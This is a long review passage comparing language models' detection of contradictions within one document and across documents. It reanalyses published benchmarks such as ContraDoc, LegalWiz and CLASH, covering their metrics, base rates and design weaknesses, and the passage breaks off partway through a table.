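# How well language models detect contradictions within one document, compared with contradictions between documents

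## What a self-contradiction is and how detection is tested

Contradiction detection is the task of finding statements that cannot both be true. Large language models have extended the task from single sentences to whole documents, so a user can paste in a contract or a staff handbook and ask whether it contradicts itself. In *Contradiction Detection in RAG Systems*, Gokul, Tenneti and Nakkiran (2025) found that models miss contradictions within one document far more often than contradictions between two documents. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means fetching documents and adding them to a model's prompt.) Later studies that gave the model two passages at a time found the reverse. Comparing these results requires knowing what each study counted as a contradiction and what it asked the model to do.

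### Definitions

A self-contradiction is a pair of statements in the same document that cannot both be true under the same reading. For example, a town guide might contain the sentence "The bridge opened in 1931" and, two pages later, "When the bridge opened in 1934, the ferry stopped running." A reader can tell from the guide alone that at least one of these statements is false. A cross-document contradiction is between statements in different documents, as when the guide has only the 1931 sentence and a page on the council's website dates the opening to 1934.

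Many papers call a contradiction between documents a "pair" or "pairwise" contradiction. *WikiContradiction* (Hsu, Li and colleagues, 2021) uses the term for any task whose input is two sentences, wherever they came from. A "pairwise" result may therefore refer to where the contradiction is or to how the researchers presented it.

The condition "under the same reading" excludes many apparent contradictions. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of one sentence about a boat sinking in the Pacific and another about a boat sinking in the Atlantic, which conflict only if they describe the same boat and the same sinking. *Finding Contradictions in Text* (de Marneffe, Rafferty and Manning, 2008) also requires that both texts concern one event. Under the strict logical definition, two sentences contradict each other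 if no possible world makes both true, but the paper loosens this to cover sentences that are "extremely unlikely to be true simultaneously". Under the looser definition, "Sally sold a boat to John" contradicts "John sold a boat to Sally", although each could have sold the other a boat.

Rules require a slightly different test, because a rule is not true or false in the way a stated date is. *CLASH* (Sami, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a study of workplace policies, treats two clauses as contradictory when both apply to some situation and no single course of action can satisfy both. A leave policy for faculty and a stricter one for temporary staff do not conflict, because no employee falls under both.

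None of these definitions depends on whether a statement is correct. If the guide and the council's page both say the bridge opened in 1931 but it opened in 1934, both are wrong but they do not contradict each other. Language models also store facts from their training, which can conflict with the text in a prompt. A survey summarised in *MillStone* (2025) separates these conflicts from conflicts among the texts in a prompt, and *Conflicts in Texts* (2025) further separates them from hallucinations, which are outputs that deviate from real-world facts or from the given input. Contradiction detection concerns only conflicts within or among the supplied texts, though a reader may need outside knowledge to see them. In an example from de Marneffe and colleagues, one text dates the founding of Microsoft's Israeli branch to 1989 and the other dates the founding of Microsoft itself to 1989. To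 see the contradiction, a reader must know that companies seldom open foreign branches in their first year.

Two documents can be compatible until a third is added, which Gokul and colleagues call a conditional contradiction. In their example, one text says the Smith family vacations in the tropics every winter, another says they ski every winter, and a third says they take only one vacation a year, always in winter. This is a contradiction only under the looser definition, since the Smiths might ski near home. *Prospects for inconsistency detection using large language models and sheaves* (2024) gives a stricter example, with the claims that the earth is flat, that the earth has a blue sky, and that flat planets have red skies. Any two of these claims can be true together, but all three cannot. *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (2026) contains a proof that such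 a set can be built for any number of items from three up. The number of possible values is one fewer than the number of items, and for every pair of items there is a statement that their values differ. The smallest case amounts to three switches, each either on or off, with a statement for each pair that the two switches are in different positions. A system that compares statements two at a time will miss such a conflict however accurate each comparison is, whether the statements are in one document or several.

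### The tradition of supplied pairs

For most of the field's history, researchers gave their systems the two statements to compare. Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of labelling a pair of texts as entailment (the first text makes the second true), contradiction or neutral. Early work used the Recognizing Textual Entailment challenges, a series of shared tests that paired short texts with one-sentence hypotheses. Few of the pairs were contradictions. De Marneffe and colleagues report 72 among the 800 pairs in the third challenge's test set.

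Bowman and colleagues overcame the scarcity of contradictions by paying people to write them. Each worker saw the caption of a photo and wrote one new caption that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. This produced 570,152 labelled pairs, divided almost evenly among the three labels. Both sentences in a pair described the same scene, which removed most doubt about whether they referred to the same thing. Researchers could now train small models to label pairs, and these are also called NLI models.

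Researchers continued to supply detectors with sentence pairs. Hsu and colleagues list seven earlier contradiction studies, on material from scientific claims to product reviews, and all seven used such pairs as input. Their own detector reads a whole Wikipedia article, but it was first trained to recognize contradiction on NLI pairs, and it compares sentences only within a paragraph, partly to save computation.

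When a test supplies the pair of sentences to compare, the model doesn't have to search for it. A whole document contains many possible pairs. Each of n sentences can be paired with n − 1 others, which counts every pair twice, so there are n(n − 1)/2 distinct pairs. *Think Wider, Detect Sharper* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) cites this figure as a reason to move away from checking pairs one by one. The contradictory documents in ContraDoc, a widely used test set with one planted contradiction per document, average 38.1 sentences, according to *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). A document of 38 sentences has 38 × 37 / 2 = 703 pairs.

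Doubling a document's length from 38 to 76 sentences roughly quadruples the number of sentence pairs, from 703 to 2,850. One of the collections that Sami and colleagues searched has 1,755 clauses, which make about 1.54 million pairs. False flags increase with the number of pairs. A checker that wrongly flags 1% of consistent pairs looks excellent on a test that supplies the pairs, but it would produce about seven false flags in a 38-sentence document with one real contradiction.

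### What the model has to do

Tests of language models differ in how much of this search the model must do. In whole-document prompting, the model receives the full text and must do the entire search. *CONTRADOC* (Li, Raheja and Kumar, 2023) uses three versions of the task, and later studies have borrowed from them.

In the simplest task, the model reads a document and answers yes or no to whether it contradicts itself. A model can correctly answer "yes" while relying on the wrong sentence, or without identifying any sentence. In the top-five task, the model is told that the document contains one contradiction and lists the five most suspicious sentences in order of likelihood. Five sentences chosen at random would include the planted one 16% of the time. Because every document in this task contains a contradiction, the task measures how well a model locates contradictions but not how often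 it raises false alarms. In the judge-then-find task, the model answers yes or no and, if it answers "yes", quotes the sentences that conflict.

In pair verification, the model receives two passages picked out in advance and decides whether they contradict each other, so it doesn't have to search for them. Details of the prompt matter here too. In one condition, Sami and colleagues showed the model only the two clauses and told it that an earlier stage had flagged them as likely contradictions, so its job was to reject pairs that didn't contradict each other. In another, they added the five clauses on either side of each one.

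The choice of candidate pairs also limits what a score can measure. In *LegalWiz* (2025), a study of synthetic legal documents, people labeled only the pairs that at least one of three automatic detectors had flagged. A contradiction that all three missed was never labeled, so it could not lower any detector's score.

Gokul and colleagues asked the model a yes/no question about a whole set of documents at once, so it had to search for contradictions across documents as well as within them.

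### How researchers score the answers

The usual measures all come from four counts. Take an invented test with 100 contradictory and 100 consistent documents, and a model that gives these answers:

| | Model answers "yes" | Model answers "no" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradictory documents | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Consistent documents | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Suppose a model checks 100 documents that each contain a contradiction and 100 consistent ones, and flags 60 of the contradictory documents and 20 of the consistent ones. Recall is the share of contradictory documents that it flags, here 60 of 100, or 60%. Precision is the share of its flags that are correct, 60 of 80, or 75%. The false-alarm rate is the share of consistent documents that it flags, 20 of 100, or 20%. Accuracy is the share of all documents that it classifies correctly, 140 of 200, or 70%. F1 combines precision and recall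 using the formula 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which gives about 67%.

Precision depends on both the model and how common contradictions are in the test. If the same model were tested on 1,000 documents of which only 50 were contradictory, it would flag 30 of those 50 and 190 of the other 950, and its precision would fall from 75% to about 14%.

The evidence hit rate measures how often the model points to the sentence that causes the contradiction. If a model correctly answers "yes" for 60 of 100 contradictory documents and quotes that sentence in 48 of them, its rate is 80% among correct "yes" answers but 48% among all contradictory documents. Tan and colleagues define both versions and show that the second equals the first multiplied by recall (80% × 60% = 48%). Papers use the same name for either, so two published rates are comparable only if they share a denominator.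 Li and colleagues count a hit when the model quotes the planted sentence, even if it doesn't quote the sentence it conflicts with. Tan and colleagues point out that a model could score perfectly by quoting the entire document, so they also measure the precision of the quoted sentences.

Accuracy can be misleading on a balanced test. In the example, a model that answers "no" to all 200 documents gets 100 right, so its accuracy is 50% even though its recall is zero. A model that always answers "yes" also has 50% accuracy, with perfect recall and a false-alarm rate of 100%. F1 does not solve the problem, because always answering "yes" gives an F1 of 67%, the same as the working model in the table.

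Some models give nearly the same answer for every document. When Li and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the yes/no question, it detected about one of the 449 contradictory documents, a recall of 0.2%, and its accuracy was 50.1%. On the judge-then-find task, Llama 2 had a recall of 95% and a precision of 50%, and by their figures it also flagged about 98% of the consistent documents. Llama 2 had a higher F1 than GPT-4 (65% compared with 54%), although it judged only about half of the documents correctly and GPT-4 judged about two thirds correctly.

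A model can also shift from mostly answering "no" to mostly answering "yes" without getting better at the task. Chen and colleagues tested a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, with and without chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to reason step by step before answering. With it, recall rose from 18.3% to 70.1%, but accuracy stayed at about 52%. Their precision figures imply that the false-alarm rate also rose, from roughly 13% to 66%, so much of the apparent gain came from the model answering "yes" more often. A difference in recall between two kinds of contradiction could have the same cause, so it is hard to interpret without the false-alarm rate for each kind.

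### Where the test contradictions come from

Natural contradictions are rare and take a lot of work to find, so most researchers make their own. They usually start with a document they assume is consistent. A language model picks a statement and writes a sentence that contradicts it, and the researchers either insert the new sentence or replace the original with it. An inserted sentence conflicts directly with the original statement, which is still in the document. If the new sentence replaces the original, the document contradicts itself only if another passage repeats or depends on what the original said. ContraDoc contains 271 documents made by replacement and 178 made by insertion, and Li and colleagues had two people check each one.

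Other studies construct their documents differently. Chen and colleagues also delete and swap passages to make training documents, and leave most of the checking to a second model. Gokul and colleagues have a model write a whole paragraph around the contradicting statement. They add this paragraph to the original document to create a self-contradiction, or separately to the set to create a cross-document contradiction. Sami and colleagues wrote the conflicting clauses for their two workplace collections themselves.

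Researchers who plant a contradiction know the right answer, but the planted contradiction may not resemble the mistakes that people make. Li and colleagues acknowledge this about their own documents. Older work on supplied pairs found evidence of such a gap. Of the 131 contradictions that de Marneffe and colleagues gathered from news, Wikipedia and similar sources, 29% involved mismatched numbers, compared with 8.8% in a standard entailment set. Planting also assumes that the untouched documents are consistent. If one of them already contained a contradiction, a model that found it would be marked as raising a false alarm.

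Some test collections use naturally occurring contradictions. Hsu and colleagues took 1,105 Wikipedia articles that editors had tagged as self-contradictory, and used later versions without the tag as consistent examples. Such collections are unusual. A review cited by Sami and colleagues covered 46 studies of conflicts between regulations and found that 87% of the conflict cases were synthetic.

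## The experiment that compared both kinds directly

Gokul and colleagues used nearly the same procedure to plant contradictions within documents and between documents, then asked models the same question about both. Their paper is therefore the most direct comparison of how often models notice each kind when they have to search for it.

The experiment tested whether a language model could check a RAG system's retrieved documents for contradictions. Checking the documents in small groups would be slow and expensive, since 20 documents form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. The researchers therefore gave the model the whole set in a single prompt.

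### Building the document sets

The original documents came from HotpotQA, a question-answering collection whose questions require combining facts from several documents. Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, wrote the contradicting text. To plant a self-contradiction, the authors used the following steps:

1. They picked a document from a set and asked Claude to extract either its most important or its least important sentence.
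2. They asked Claude to modify that sentence "to suggest otherwise".
3. They asked Claude to continue the modified sentence with a paragraph of a chosen length.
4. They added the modified sentence and its paragraph to the original document, which kept its original sentence.

To create a cross-document contradiction, the authors followed the same three steps, then added the new text to the set as a separate document, either near the original or far from it. They left the original unchanged.

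Conditional contradictions needed a different procedure. Claude received the first sentence of a document as a topic and wrote three short new documents about it. Its instructions were to avoid a direct conflict between any two of them, but to have the third make it impossible for the other two both to be true.

The finished test had 1,867 document sets. Of these, 491 contained a self-contradiction, 356 a cross-document contradiction and 320 a conditional contradiction. The other 700 contained none. The paper does not give the number of documents in a set, so it is unclear how much text the models had to search.

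The experiment tested two Anthropic models, Claude 3 Sonnet and the smaller Claude 3 Haiku, and two Meta models, Llama 3.3 70B and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. The main task was a yes/no question: "Do the documents contain conflicting information?" The experiment used both a basic prompt and chain-of-thought prompting for this question.

### Detection rates

With both prompts, all four models detected cross-document contradictions more often than self-contradictions. The detection rates below are averages over two runs. The paper does not report false-alarm rates, so these are calculated from its other figures, as explained later.

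| Model | Prompt | Cross-document contradictions detected | Self-contradictions detected | False-alarm rate (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | Basic | 56.7% | 21.0% | 5.4% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | Chain of thought | 83.1% | 45.4% | 4.9% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Basic | 5.7% | 2.3% | 0.6% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Chain of thought | 64.0% | 20.4% | 3.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Basic | 89.0% | 33.3% | 8.2% |
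| Llama 3.3 70B | Chain of thought | 48.8% | 2.5% | 0.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Basic | 2.0% | 0.7% | 0.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Chain of thought | 39.3% | 22.5% | 21.6% |

Llama 3.3 70B with the basic prompt had the largest gap, detecting 89.0% of cross-document contradictions but only 33.3% of self-contradictions. Claude 3 Sonnet with chain-of-thought prompting did best on self-contradictions but still missed more than half of them.

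Sampling error cannot explain gaps this large. The standard error of a proportion p measured on n items is √(p(1 − p)/n). For Llama 3.3 70B with the basic prompt, this is 1.7 percentage points for the 356 cross-document sets and 2.1 for the 491 self-contradiction sets. The standard error of the difference is √(1.7² + 2.1²), or about 2.7 points, so the 95% confidence interval for the 55.7-point gap is about 50 to 61 points.

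Five other combinations have gaps of at least 16.8 points, with margins of error no larger than 6.3 points. The two exceptions are small models that almost never answered "yes" when given the basic prompt. Claude 3 Haiku's gap is 3.4 points, give or take 2.8. Llama 3.1 8B's gap is only 1.3 points, which could easily be due to chance. Rerunning the models also made little difference, with the largest reported run-to-run variation in any of these rates being 1.6 points.

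### False alarms

The published precision and recall determine the false-alarm rates in the table. Llama 3.1 8B with chain-of-thought prompting can serve as an example:

- Its recall was 30.1%, so it flagged about 351 of the 1,167 sets that contained a contradiction of any type.
- Its precision was 69.9%, so those 351 correct flags were 69.9% of all its flags, which must have numbered about 503.
- The remaining 151 or so flags were false alarms. Divided by the 700 consistent sets, they give a false-alarm rate of 21.6%.

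The false-alarm rate is recall × (1,167 / 700) × (1 − precision) / precision. Accuracy calculated from the same counts matches the published accuracy to within about 0.001 for all eight combinations, which supports this derivation.

Llama 3.1 8B with chain-of-thought prompting therefore said "yes" to 22.5% of the sets with a self-contradiction and to 21.6% of the consistent ones (its false-alarm rate). The difference is well within sampling error, so there is no evidence that the model detected self-contradictions. Claude 3 Haiku said "yes" to slightly fewer of the sets with a self-contradiction, 20.4%, but its false-alarm rate was only 3.1%, so it did detect some. Llama did detect some cross-document contradictions, since it said "yes" to 39.3% of the sets that had one, well above its false-alarm rate.

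The paper describes all the models as precise but cautious, meaning that they miss many contradictions but are very reliable when they flag one. This overstates the reliability of Llama 3.1 8B, whose precision of 69.9% is not far above the 62.5% that a model would get by always answering "yes", because 62.5% of the sets contain a contradiction. Always answering "yes" would also give an accuracy of 62.5%, and only Claude 3 Sonnet with chain-of-thought prompting (71.0%) and Llama 3.3 70B with the basic prompt (67.9%) were more accurate than that.

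The false-alarm rates also show that a general tendency to answer "yes" does not explain the gap. With the basic prompt, Llama 3.3 70B flagged 89.0% of the sets with contradictions between documents but only 8.2% of the consistent sets.

The consistent sets are an imperfect comparison because every set with a contradiction also contains text that Claude wrote. This text forms an extra document in the cross-document sets and makes one document longer in the self-contradiction sets. A stricter test would have included sets with a Claude-written paragraph that contradicts nothing, added in each of these two ways. The paper describes no such control, so an unusual extra document could have prompted some of the "yes" answers in the cross-document sets.

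### Effects of prompting, importance, position and length

Chain-of-thought prompting raised the accuracy of both Claude models, from 53.9% to 71.0% for Claude 3 Sonnet and from 39.5% to 57.8% for Haiku. Sonnet's detection improved, since it found more contradictions of both kinds while its false-alarm rate fell slightly. The gap between the two kinds remained, at 35.7 points with the basic prompt and 37.7 with chain-of-thought prompting.

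Chain-of-thought prompting had the opposite effect on Llama 3.3 70B. Accuracy fell from 67.9% to 49.7%, and detection of self-contradictions fell from 33.3% to 2.5%. The model also almost stopped raising false alarms, so the prompt seems to have made it much more reluctant to answer "yes". The paper says that chain-of-thought prompting made the Llama models worse, but the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B rose from 38.0% to 48.2%, while its false-alarm rate rose from 0.4% to 21.6%.

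Every combination of model and prompt except Llama 3.1 8B with the basic prompt did better when the planted text contradicted the document's most important sentence than when it contradicted the least important one. The difference was larger for Claude 3 and Llama 3.3 70B than for Llama 3.1 8B. Chain-of-thought prompting widened the difference for the Claude models.

For cross-document contradictions, the experiment compared sets in which the two documents were near each other with sets in which they were far apart. Most models did about as well or slightly better when they were far apart. Claude 3 Sonnet did 18.8 points better with the basic prompt, but the difference was only 0.7 points with chain-of-thought prompting.

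Most models were slightly worse at detecting contradictions when the planted text was longer. Llama 3.3 70B with the basic prompt detected 61.8% of contradictions when the planted text was 1 to 50 words long and 53.4% when it was 151 to 200 words long. These figures probably combine self-contradictions and cross-document contradictions, because the model's detection rate for the two together is about 57%. If so, they don't show whether longer text makes self-contradictions in particular harder to detect.

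### Identifying the type and the documents

Another task tested whether models could identify the type of contradiction in a set. Every set had a contradiction, and the prompt defined the three types. Claude 3 Sonnet with the basic prompt did best, with 40.1% accuracy. Always answering "self-contradiction", the most common type, would have been more accurate, at 42.1%.

The paper also reports macro F1 for this task, which is the average of the F1 scores for each type, but this score is harder to interpret. Llama 3.1 8B with chain-of-thought prompting has a reported macro F1 of 0.056 and an accuracy of 39.9%. With three types and that accuracy, macro F1 could not be lower than about 0.19. The calculation may have treated malformed answers as additional types.

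In a third task, the models listed the documents that contained the conflict. Each list was scored by its Jaccard similarity to the correct list, which is the number of documents on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Llama 3.3 70B with the basic prompt scored 0.727 when the prompt included the type of contradiction and 0.547 when it did not. Including the type also reveals how many documents to look for: one for a self-contradiction, two for a cross-document contradiction and three for a conditional one. Claude 3 Sonnet with chain-of-thought prompting scored 0.551 with the type and 0.624 without it. The paper does not give separate scores for each type, so these results do not show whether models locate self-contradictions less well than cross-document ones.

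### How the authors interpret the gap

Gokul and colleagues conclude that language models are better at comparing information across documents than at checking a single document for internal consistency. They describe the ranking as stable across models, with cross-document contradictions the easiest to detect, conditional contradictions next, and self-contradictions generally the hardest.

Their figures clearly support the first place in this ranking, but not always the order of the other two. Subtracting the self-contradictions and cross-document contradictions that each model found from its total gives an estimate for the conditional ones. By this estimate, Claude 3 Sonnet with the basic prompt detected about 13% of conditional contradictions, compared with 21.0% of self-contradictions. With chain-of-thought prompting, the two rates were almost equal, at about 44% and 45%. Llama 3.3 70B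 detected a larger share of conditional contradictions than of self-contradictions with either prompt.

The paper's conclusion also goes further than the experiment supports. The experiment measured how often models answered "yes" for two kinds of document set. The difference could come from the boundary between documents, but it could also come from other differences between the sets or from how the models interpreted the question.

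### Weaknesses in the design

Some of the planted contradictions may not be contradictions. The paper acknowledges that its procedure has no automatic quality control and relies on human checking. Two expert annotators examined a sample of 50 self-contradictions, 50 cross-document contradictions and 40 conditional ones. They recognized a contradiction in 84 of the 100 self-contradiction and cross-document items, but in only 17 of the 40 conditional ones. Their overall agreement rate was 74%.

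The annotators had an easier task than the models. They had to judge one document, one pair or one group of three, rather than search through a larger set. They also saw only items with a planted contradiction, so the check provides no human false-alarm rate to compare with the models'.

The authors reviewed the 16 self-contradiction and cross-document items that the annotators had rejected and concluded that all of them were contradictory. Even if the annotators were right, invalid items could not explain most of the gap. The authors do not report how many of the 16 were of each kind. In the worst case, all were self-contradictions, leaving 34 valid items out of 50, or 68%. If 68% of all self-contradiction items in the test were valid and Llama 3.3 70B never flagged an invalid one, its detection rate on valid self-contradictions would rise from 33.3% to 49%, still far below its 89.0% for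 cross-document contradictions. By the same calculation, Claude 3 Sonnet with chain-of-thought prompting would reach 67%, compared with 83.1% for cross-document contradictions.

The conditional items are much less reliable. In the paper's example, the first two documents are identical short descriptions of an artist called David C, and the third says that David C devotes all available time to a single pursuit. The three documents don't conflict. This may be a printing mistake, but together with the annotators' result of 17 out of 40, it is a good reason to leave conditional contradictions out of any comparison.

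The self-contradiction examples have a different problem. Both of the paper's examples place the altered sentence directly after the original, whereas two conflicting rules in a real handbook may be pages apart. In one example, a sentence says that the basketball player Tyler Scott entered a league's all-time top five scorers on February 26, 2017. The next sentence says that he did not, and the planted paragraph then praises his perseverance despite missing the record. The other example is about blood-pressure receptors.

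Examples like these make the low detection rates more surprising, because the model does not have to connect distant passages. They also make the results harder to apply to ordinary documents, because a sentence immediately followed by its own denial looks more like an editing accident than like the contradictions that build up as people revise a text. The annotators had marked the Tyler Scott example as free of contradiction, so even careful readers can miss this kind of contradiction.

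The two conditions also differ in how prominent the contradiction is. In one cross-document example, the original document opens by describing Apple Remote Desktop as a Macintosh application produced by Apple, and the planted document opens with almost the same sentence, negated. In the Tyler Scott example, the denial is in the middle of a longer biography. Gokul and colleagues did not test whether models would find self-contradictions more easily if they were as prominent as the cross-document contradictions.

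The planted Apple document has another flaw. It denies that the program is a Macintosh application produced by Apple, then calls it "a software application developed by Apple Inc." The statements are at least in tension, so a model might answer "yes" because of this document alone. If other planted documents have the same flaw, some cross-document sets gave the models a second chance to notice a conflict. Gokul and colleagues do not report checking for this.

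Claude 3 Sonnet wrote the planted text and was also one of the models tested. A model's own writing might be easier or harder for it to judge than other text. This cannot fully explain the gap, because Llama 3.3 70B had an even larger one.

The most serious weakness may be the wording of the yes/no question, which is whether "the documents" contain conflicting information. A model could reasonably take this to mean conflicts between documents, and then "no" is the correct answer for a set in which one document contradicts itself but agrees with all the others. The yes/no prompt does not mention self-contradictions, although the prompt for naming the type of contradiction defines them. The annotators also had clearer instructions, which were to decide whether a document contained information that contradicted itself.

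Some models evidently counted conflicts within a document at least part of the time. Claude 3 Sonnet with chain-of-thought prompting answered "yes" for 45.4% of the self-contradiction sets, compared with 4.9% of the consistent ones. But a model that sometimes took the question to cover only conflicts between documents would produce a gap like the one Gokul and colleagues found, even if it noticed both kinds equally well. They did not repeat the test with a question about conflicts "within any document or between documents", which would show how much the wording matters.

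### Newer models

All four models date from 2024, and the authors warn that other models, such as GPT-4, might show a different pattern. No one appears to have published a replication on newer models.

A more recent test had the material for a direct comparison. Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination*, planted ten contradictions within single files and ten between files in the documentation of each of 16 software projects. They had GPT-5.6 edit existing passages, so neither kind of contradiction added a document. Four separate GPT-5.6 judges had to agree that the two passages could not both be true and that the edited passage did not contradict itself.

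These precautions address several of the weaknesses in the earlier experiment. However, Qi and colleagues were studying how groups of AI agents work together, and they report only a combined score for both kinds of contradiction. Using their system to share findings, one agent running Claude 5 Sonnet found 10.6% of the planted contradictions among 320 passages, and eight agents together found 57.5%. Publishing separate scores for contradictions within and between files would show whether the gap persists in a newer model.

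Other results suggest that a model's age and training can greatly affect how well it detects contradictions. In *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025), models received 380 sets of contradictory statements about where objects lay on a fictional map. They could either work out how two objects were related or point out that the statements were inconsistent. GPT-4o pointed out the inconsistency in 15% of cases, Llama 3 8B in 9%, and o4-mini, which was trained to reason before answering, in 99%.

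The advantage of reasoning models is sometimes smaller. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) tested open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on chains of premises that contradicted each other. Five models trained to follow instructions never detected the contradiction. Models trained for reasoning did better, but none reached the benchmark's 95% threshold. Both studies used short lists of artificial statements, so neither provides direct evidence of how detecting self-contradictions differs from detecting cross-document contradictions.

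Sami and colleagues cite the experiment but did not repeat it, and they used newer models. When they gave Mistral Large 3.2 and Llama 4 Maverick one policy document at a time and asked for all its self-contradictions, recall was above 90% and precision was below 14%. The models could not have found cross-document contradictions in this test because they never saw two documents together. When they were given candidate pairs instead, the models missed more cross-document contradictions than self-contradictions, the reverse of what Gokul and colleagues had found.

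## Studies that give the model candidate pairs

LegalWiz and CLASH both gave models pairs of passages and tested separately how well they recognized self-contradictions and cross-document contradictions. In both studies, models scored better on self-contradictions, the opposite of what Gokul and colleagues found when models had to search a set of documents. This reversal is weaker than the published scores suggest. In LegalWiz, much of the difference arises because the two sets of pairs contained different proportions of real contradictions. CLASH reworded the cross-document contradictions but not the self-contradictions.

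### Synthetic legal documents

*LegalWiz* describes a test built from 50 legal documents, such as contracts and internal policies, for a fictional aerospace company. A language model wrote the documents and then planted contradictions in some of them. It blended each contradicting statement either into the same document as the original sentence, ideally away from it, or into a different document. The prompts banned hedging words such as "however" and "may", but human raters still noticed a contradiction in only 43% of cases.

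To find candidate pairs, the researchers matched each sentence with up to five of the most similar sentences, then compared three detectors:

- The first was a small NLI model.
- The second was GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, which saw only the two sentences and judged whether they contradicted each other.
- The third was a hybrid of the two. When they disagreed, the more confident one decided.

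The researchers pooled the detectors' output with the contradictions they had planted, so the pool could miss only accidental contradictions. People labeled every pair after reading the text around it. This produced 100 within-document pairs and 306 between-document pairs.

The GPT-4o judge had an F1 of 75.3% on self-contradictions and 46.9% on cross-document contradictions. The hybrid's F1 scores were 89.5% and 70.9%. The paper concludes that cross-document contradictions are much harder to detect.

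### How base rates affect the LegalWiz scores

F1 depends partly on the base rate, the share of pairs that are real contradictions. The paper does not state the base rates, but its other figures are enough to calculate them. If a set contains N real contradictions, a detector with recall r and precision p makes N(1 − r) misses and N × r(1 − p)/p false alarms, which together are all its errors. On the 306 cross-document pairs, the GPT-4o judge was 66.7% accurate, so it made 102 errors. Its recall was 88.2% and its precision was 31.9%, so N is 51. The same calculation gives 38 real contradictions among the 100 pairs from within documents. The results for all three detectors produce the same two counts.

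The base rates were therefore 38% for self-contradictions and 17% for cross-document contradictions. The full counts follow:

| Detector | Kind of pair | Real contradictions flagged | Consistent pairs flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o judge | Same document | 29 of 38 (76.3%) | 10 of 62 (16.1%) | 75.3% |
| GPT-4o judge | Different documents | 45 of 51 (88.2%) | 96 of 255 (37.6%) | 46.9% |
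| Hybrid | Same document | 34 of 38 (89.5%) | 4 of 62 (6.5%) | 89.5% |
| Hybrid | Different documents | 39 of 51 (76.5%) | 20 of 255 (7.8%) | 70.9% |
| NLI model | Same document | 31 of 38 (81.6%) | 52 of 62 (83.9%) | 51.2% |
| NLI model | Different documents | 34 of 51 (66.7%) | 178 of 255 (69.8%) | 25.9% |

The GPT-4o judge found a larger share of the cross-document contradictions than of the self-contradictions. Its F1 was still lower on the cross-document set because it labeled far more consistent pairs there as contradictions, and because consistent pairs made up more of that set.

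Equal base rates would remove more than half of GPT-4o's 28-point F1 gap, assuming its recall and false-alarm rate stayed the same. If 38% of the cross-document pairs had been real contradictions, then out of every 100 pairs GPT-4o would have flagged about 33.5 of the 38 contradictory ones and 23.3 of the 62 consistent ones. Its F1 would have been about 71%, 5 points below its score on self-contradictions. If the base rate for self-contradictions were lowered to 17% instead, its F1 on them would fall to about 59%, 12 points above its cross-document score. For the hybrid, equal base rates would cut the gap from 19 points to about 9 or 10.

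The remaining differences in recall could be due to chance. The GPT-4o judge's recall was 11.9 points higher for cross-document contradictions, with a 95% margin of error of about 16 points. The hybrid's recall was 13.0 points lower for them, with a margin of about 15. The difference in GPT-4o's false-alarm rates is less likely to be due to chance, at 21.5 points with a margin of 11.

These margins are calculated as if the pairs were independent, so the true margins are probably wider. The researchers altered at most 25 documents to create cross-document contradictions, but the set contains 51 real ones, so some must be accidental or share a planted statement with others. One sentence, which allows a vendor to disclose confidential information, appears in two of the paper's four cross-document examples.

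The higher false-alarm rate may be because GPT-4o did not know which documents the sentences came from, while the human annotators could read the surrounding text. In one cross-document example, one sentence names Fiona Zhang as the leader of the Internal Policy and Governance team and the other names Ravi Kumar, but the annotators marked the pair as consistent. The prompt for writing the documents asked for specific people and dates, so separate documents could easily differ on such details by accident.

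Two other features of the test limit the comparison. The consistent pairs came from the detectors' own output, so the false-alarm rates are probably much higher than they would be for ordinary sentence pairs. This affects the NLI model most, because its flags make up most of the pool. The two kinds of contradiction also differed in content. By the paper's count, 17 of the 48 self-contradictions were direct reversals of a policy, compared with 9 of the 56 cross-document contradictions.

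### How CLASH narrows the search

Sami and colleagues built CLASH to find contradictions in a whole collection of policies without being told which clauses to compare. They tested it on 100 policy documents from an unnamed local government and 43 regulations and policies from the University of South Florida. They planted 51 self-contradictions and 49 cross-document contradictions in the government collection, and 27 self-contradictions and 23 cross-document ones in the university collection.

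CLASH has five steps:

1. **Clause enrichment.** GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, adds a sentence to each clause explaining what it does and whom it covers. The clause "The supervisor shall approve all requests" might concern leave or overtime, and the added sentence makes clear that it concerns vacation leave.
2. **Retrieval.** An embedding model turns each enriched clause into a list of 768 numbers, so that clauses about similar things have similar lists. For each clause, the system retrieves the 50 nearest others.
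3. **Reranking.** A contradicting clause may not be among the most similar ones. GPT-5 mini therefore writes a hypothetical clause that would contradict the original. The system scores each retrieved clause by averaging its similarity to the original and its similarity to the hypothetical clause, then keeps the top 25.
4. **Screening.** GPT-5 mini reads the remaining pairs in batches and keeps any that might be contradictory.
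5. **Verification.** A language model judges each surviving pair separately, with the five clauses before and after each clause for context.

In the government collection, keeping 25 matches per clause and removing duplicates leaves about 31,000 of the 1.54 million possible pairs (2%). Screening then reduces these to 490, including 92 of the 100 planted contradictions. In the university collection, screening reduces 21,715 pairs to 844 and keeps all 50 planted contradictions.

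The benefit of each step depended on the collection. Sami and colleagues measured how often a matching clause appeared among the top 20 results. Enrichment raised this rate from 74% to 98% for the university collection, but only from 80% to 81% for the local government collection. Reranking then helped the government collection more, raising its rate to 88%, while the university collection's rate was already close to its maximum.

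### The effect of surrounding clauses

Policies often state a general rule in one clause and an exception in the next. A model given the general rule without the exception may wrongly report that the rule contradicts a clause elsewhere that relies on the exception. The table compares verification when the model is given only the two clauses and when it is given the surrounding clauses as well.

| Collection | Model | Found, clauses alone | False flags, clauses alone | Found, with context | False flags, with context |
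|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government (100 planted) | GPT-5.1 | 81 | 29 | 76 | 5 |
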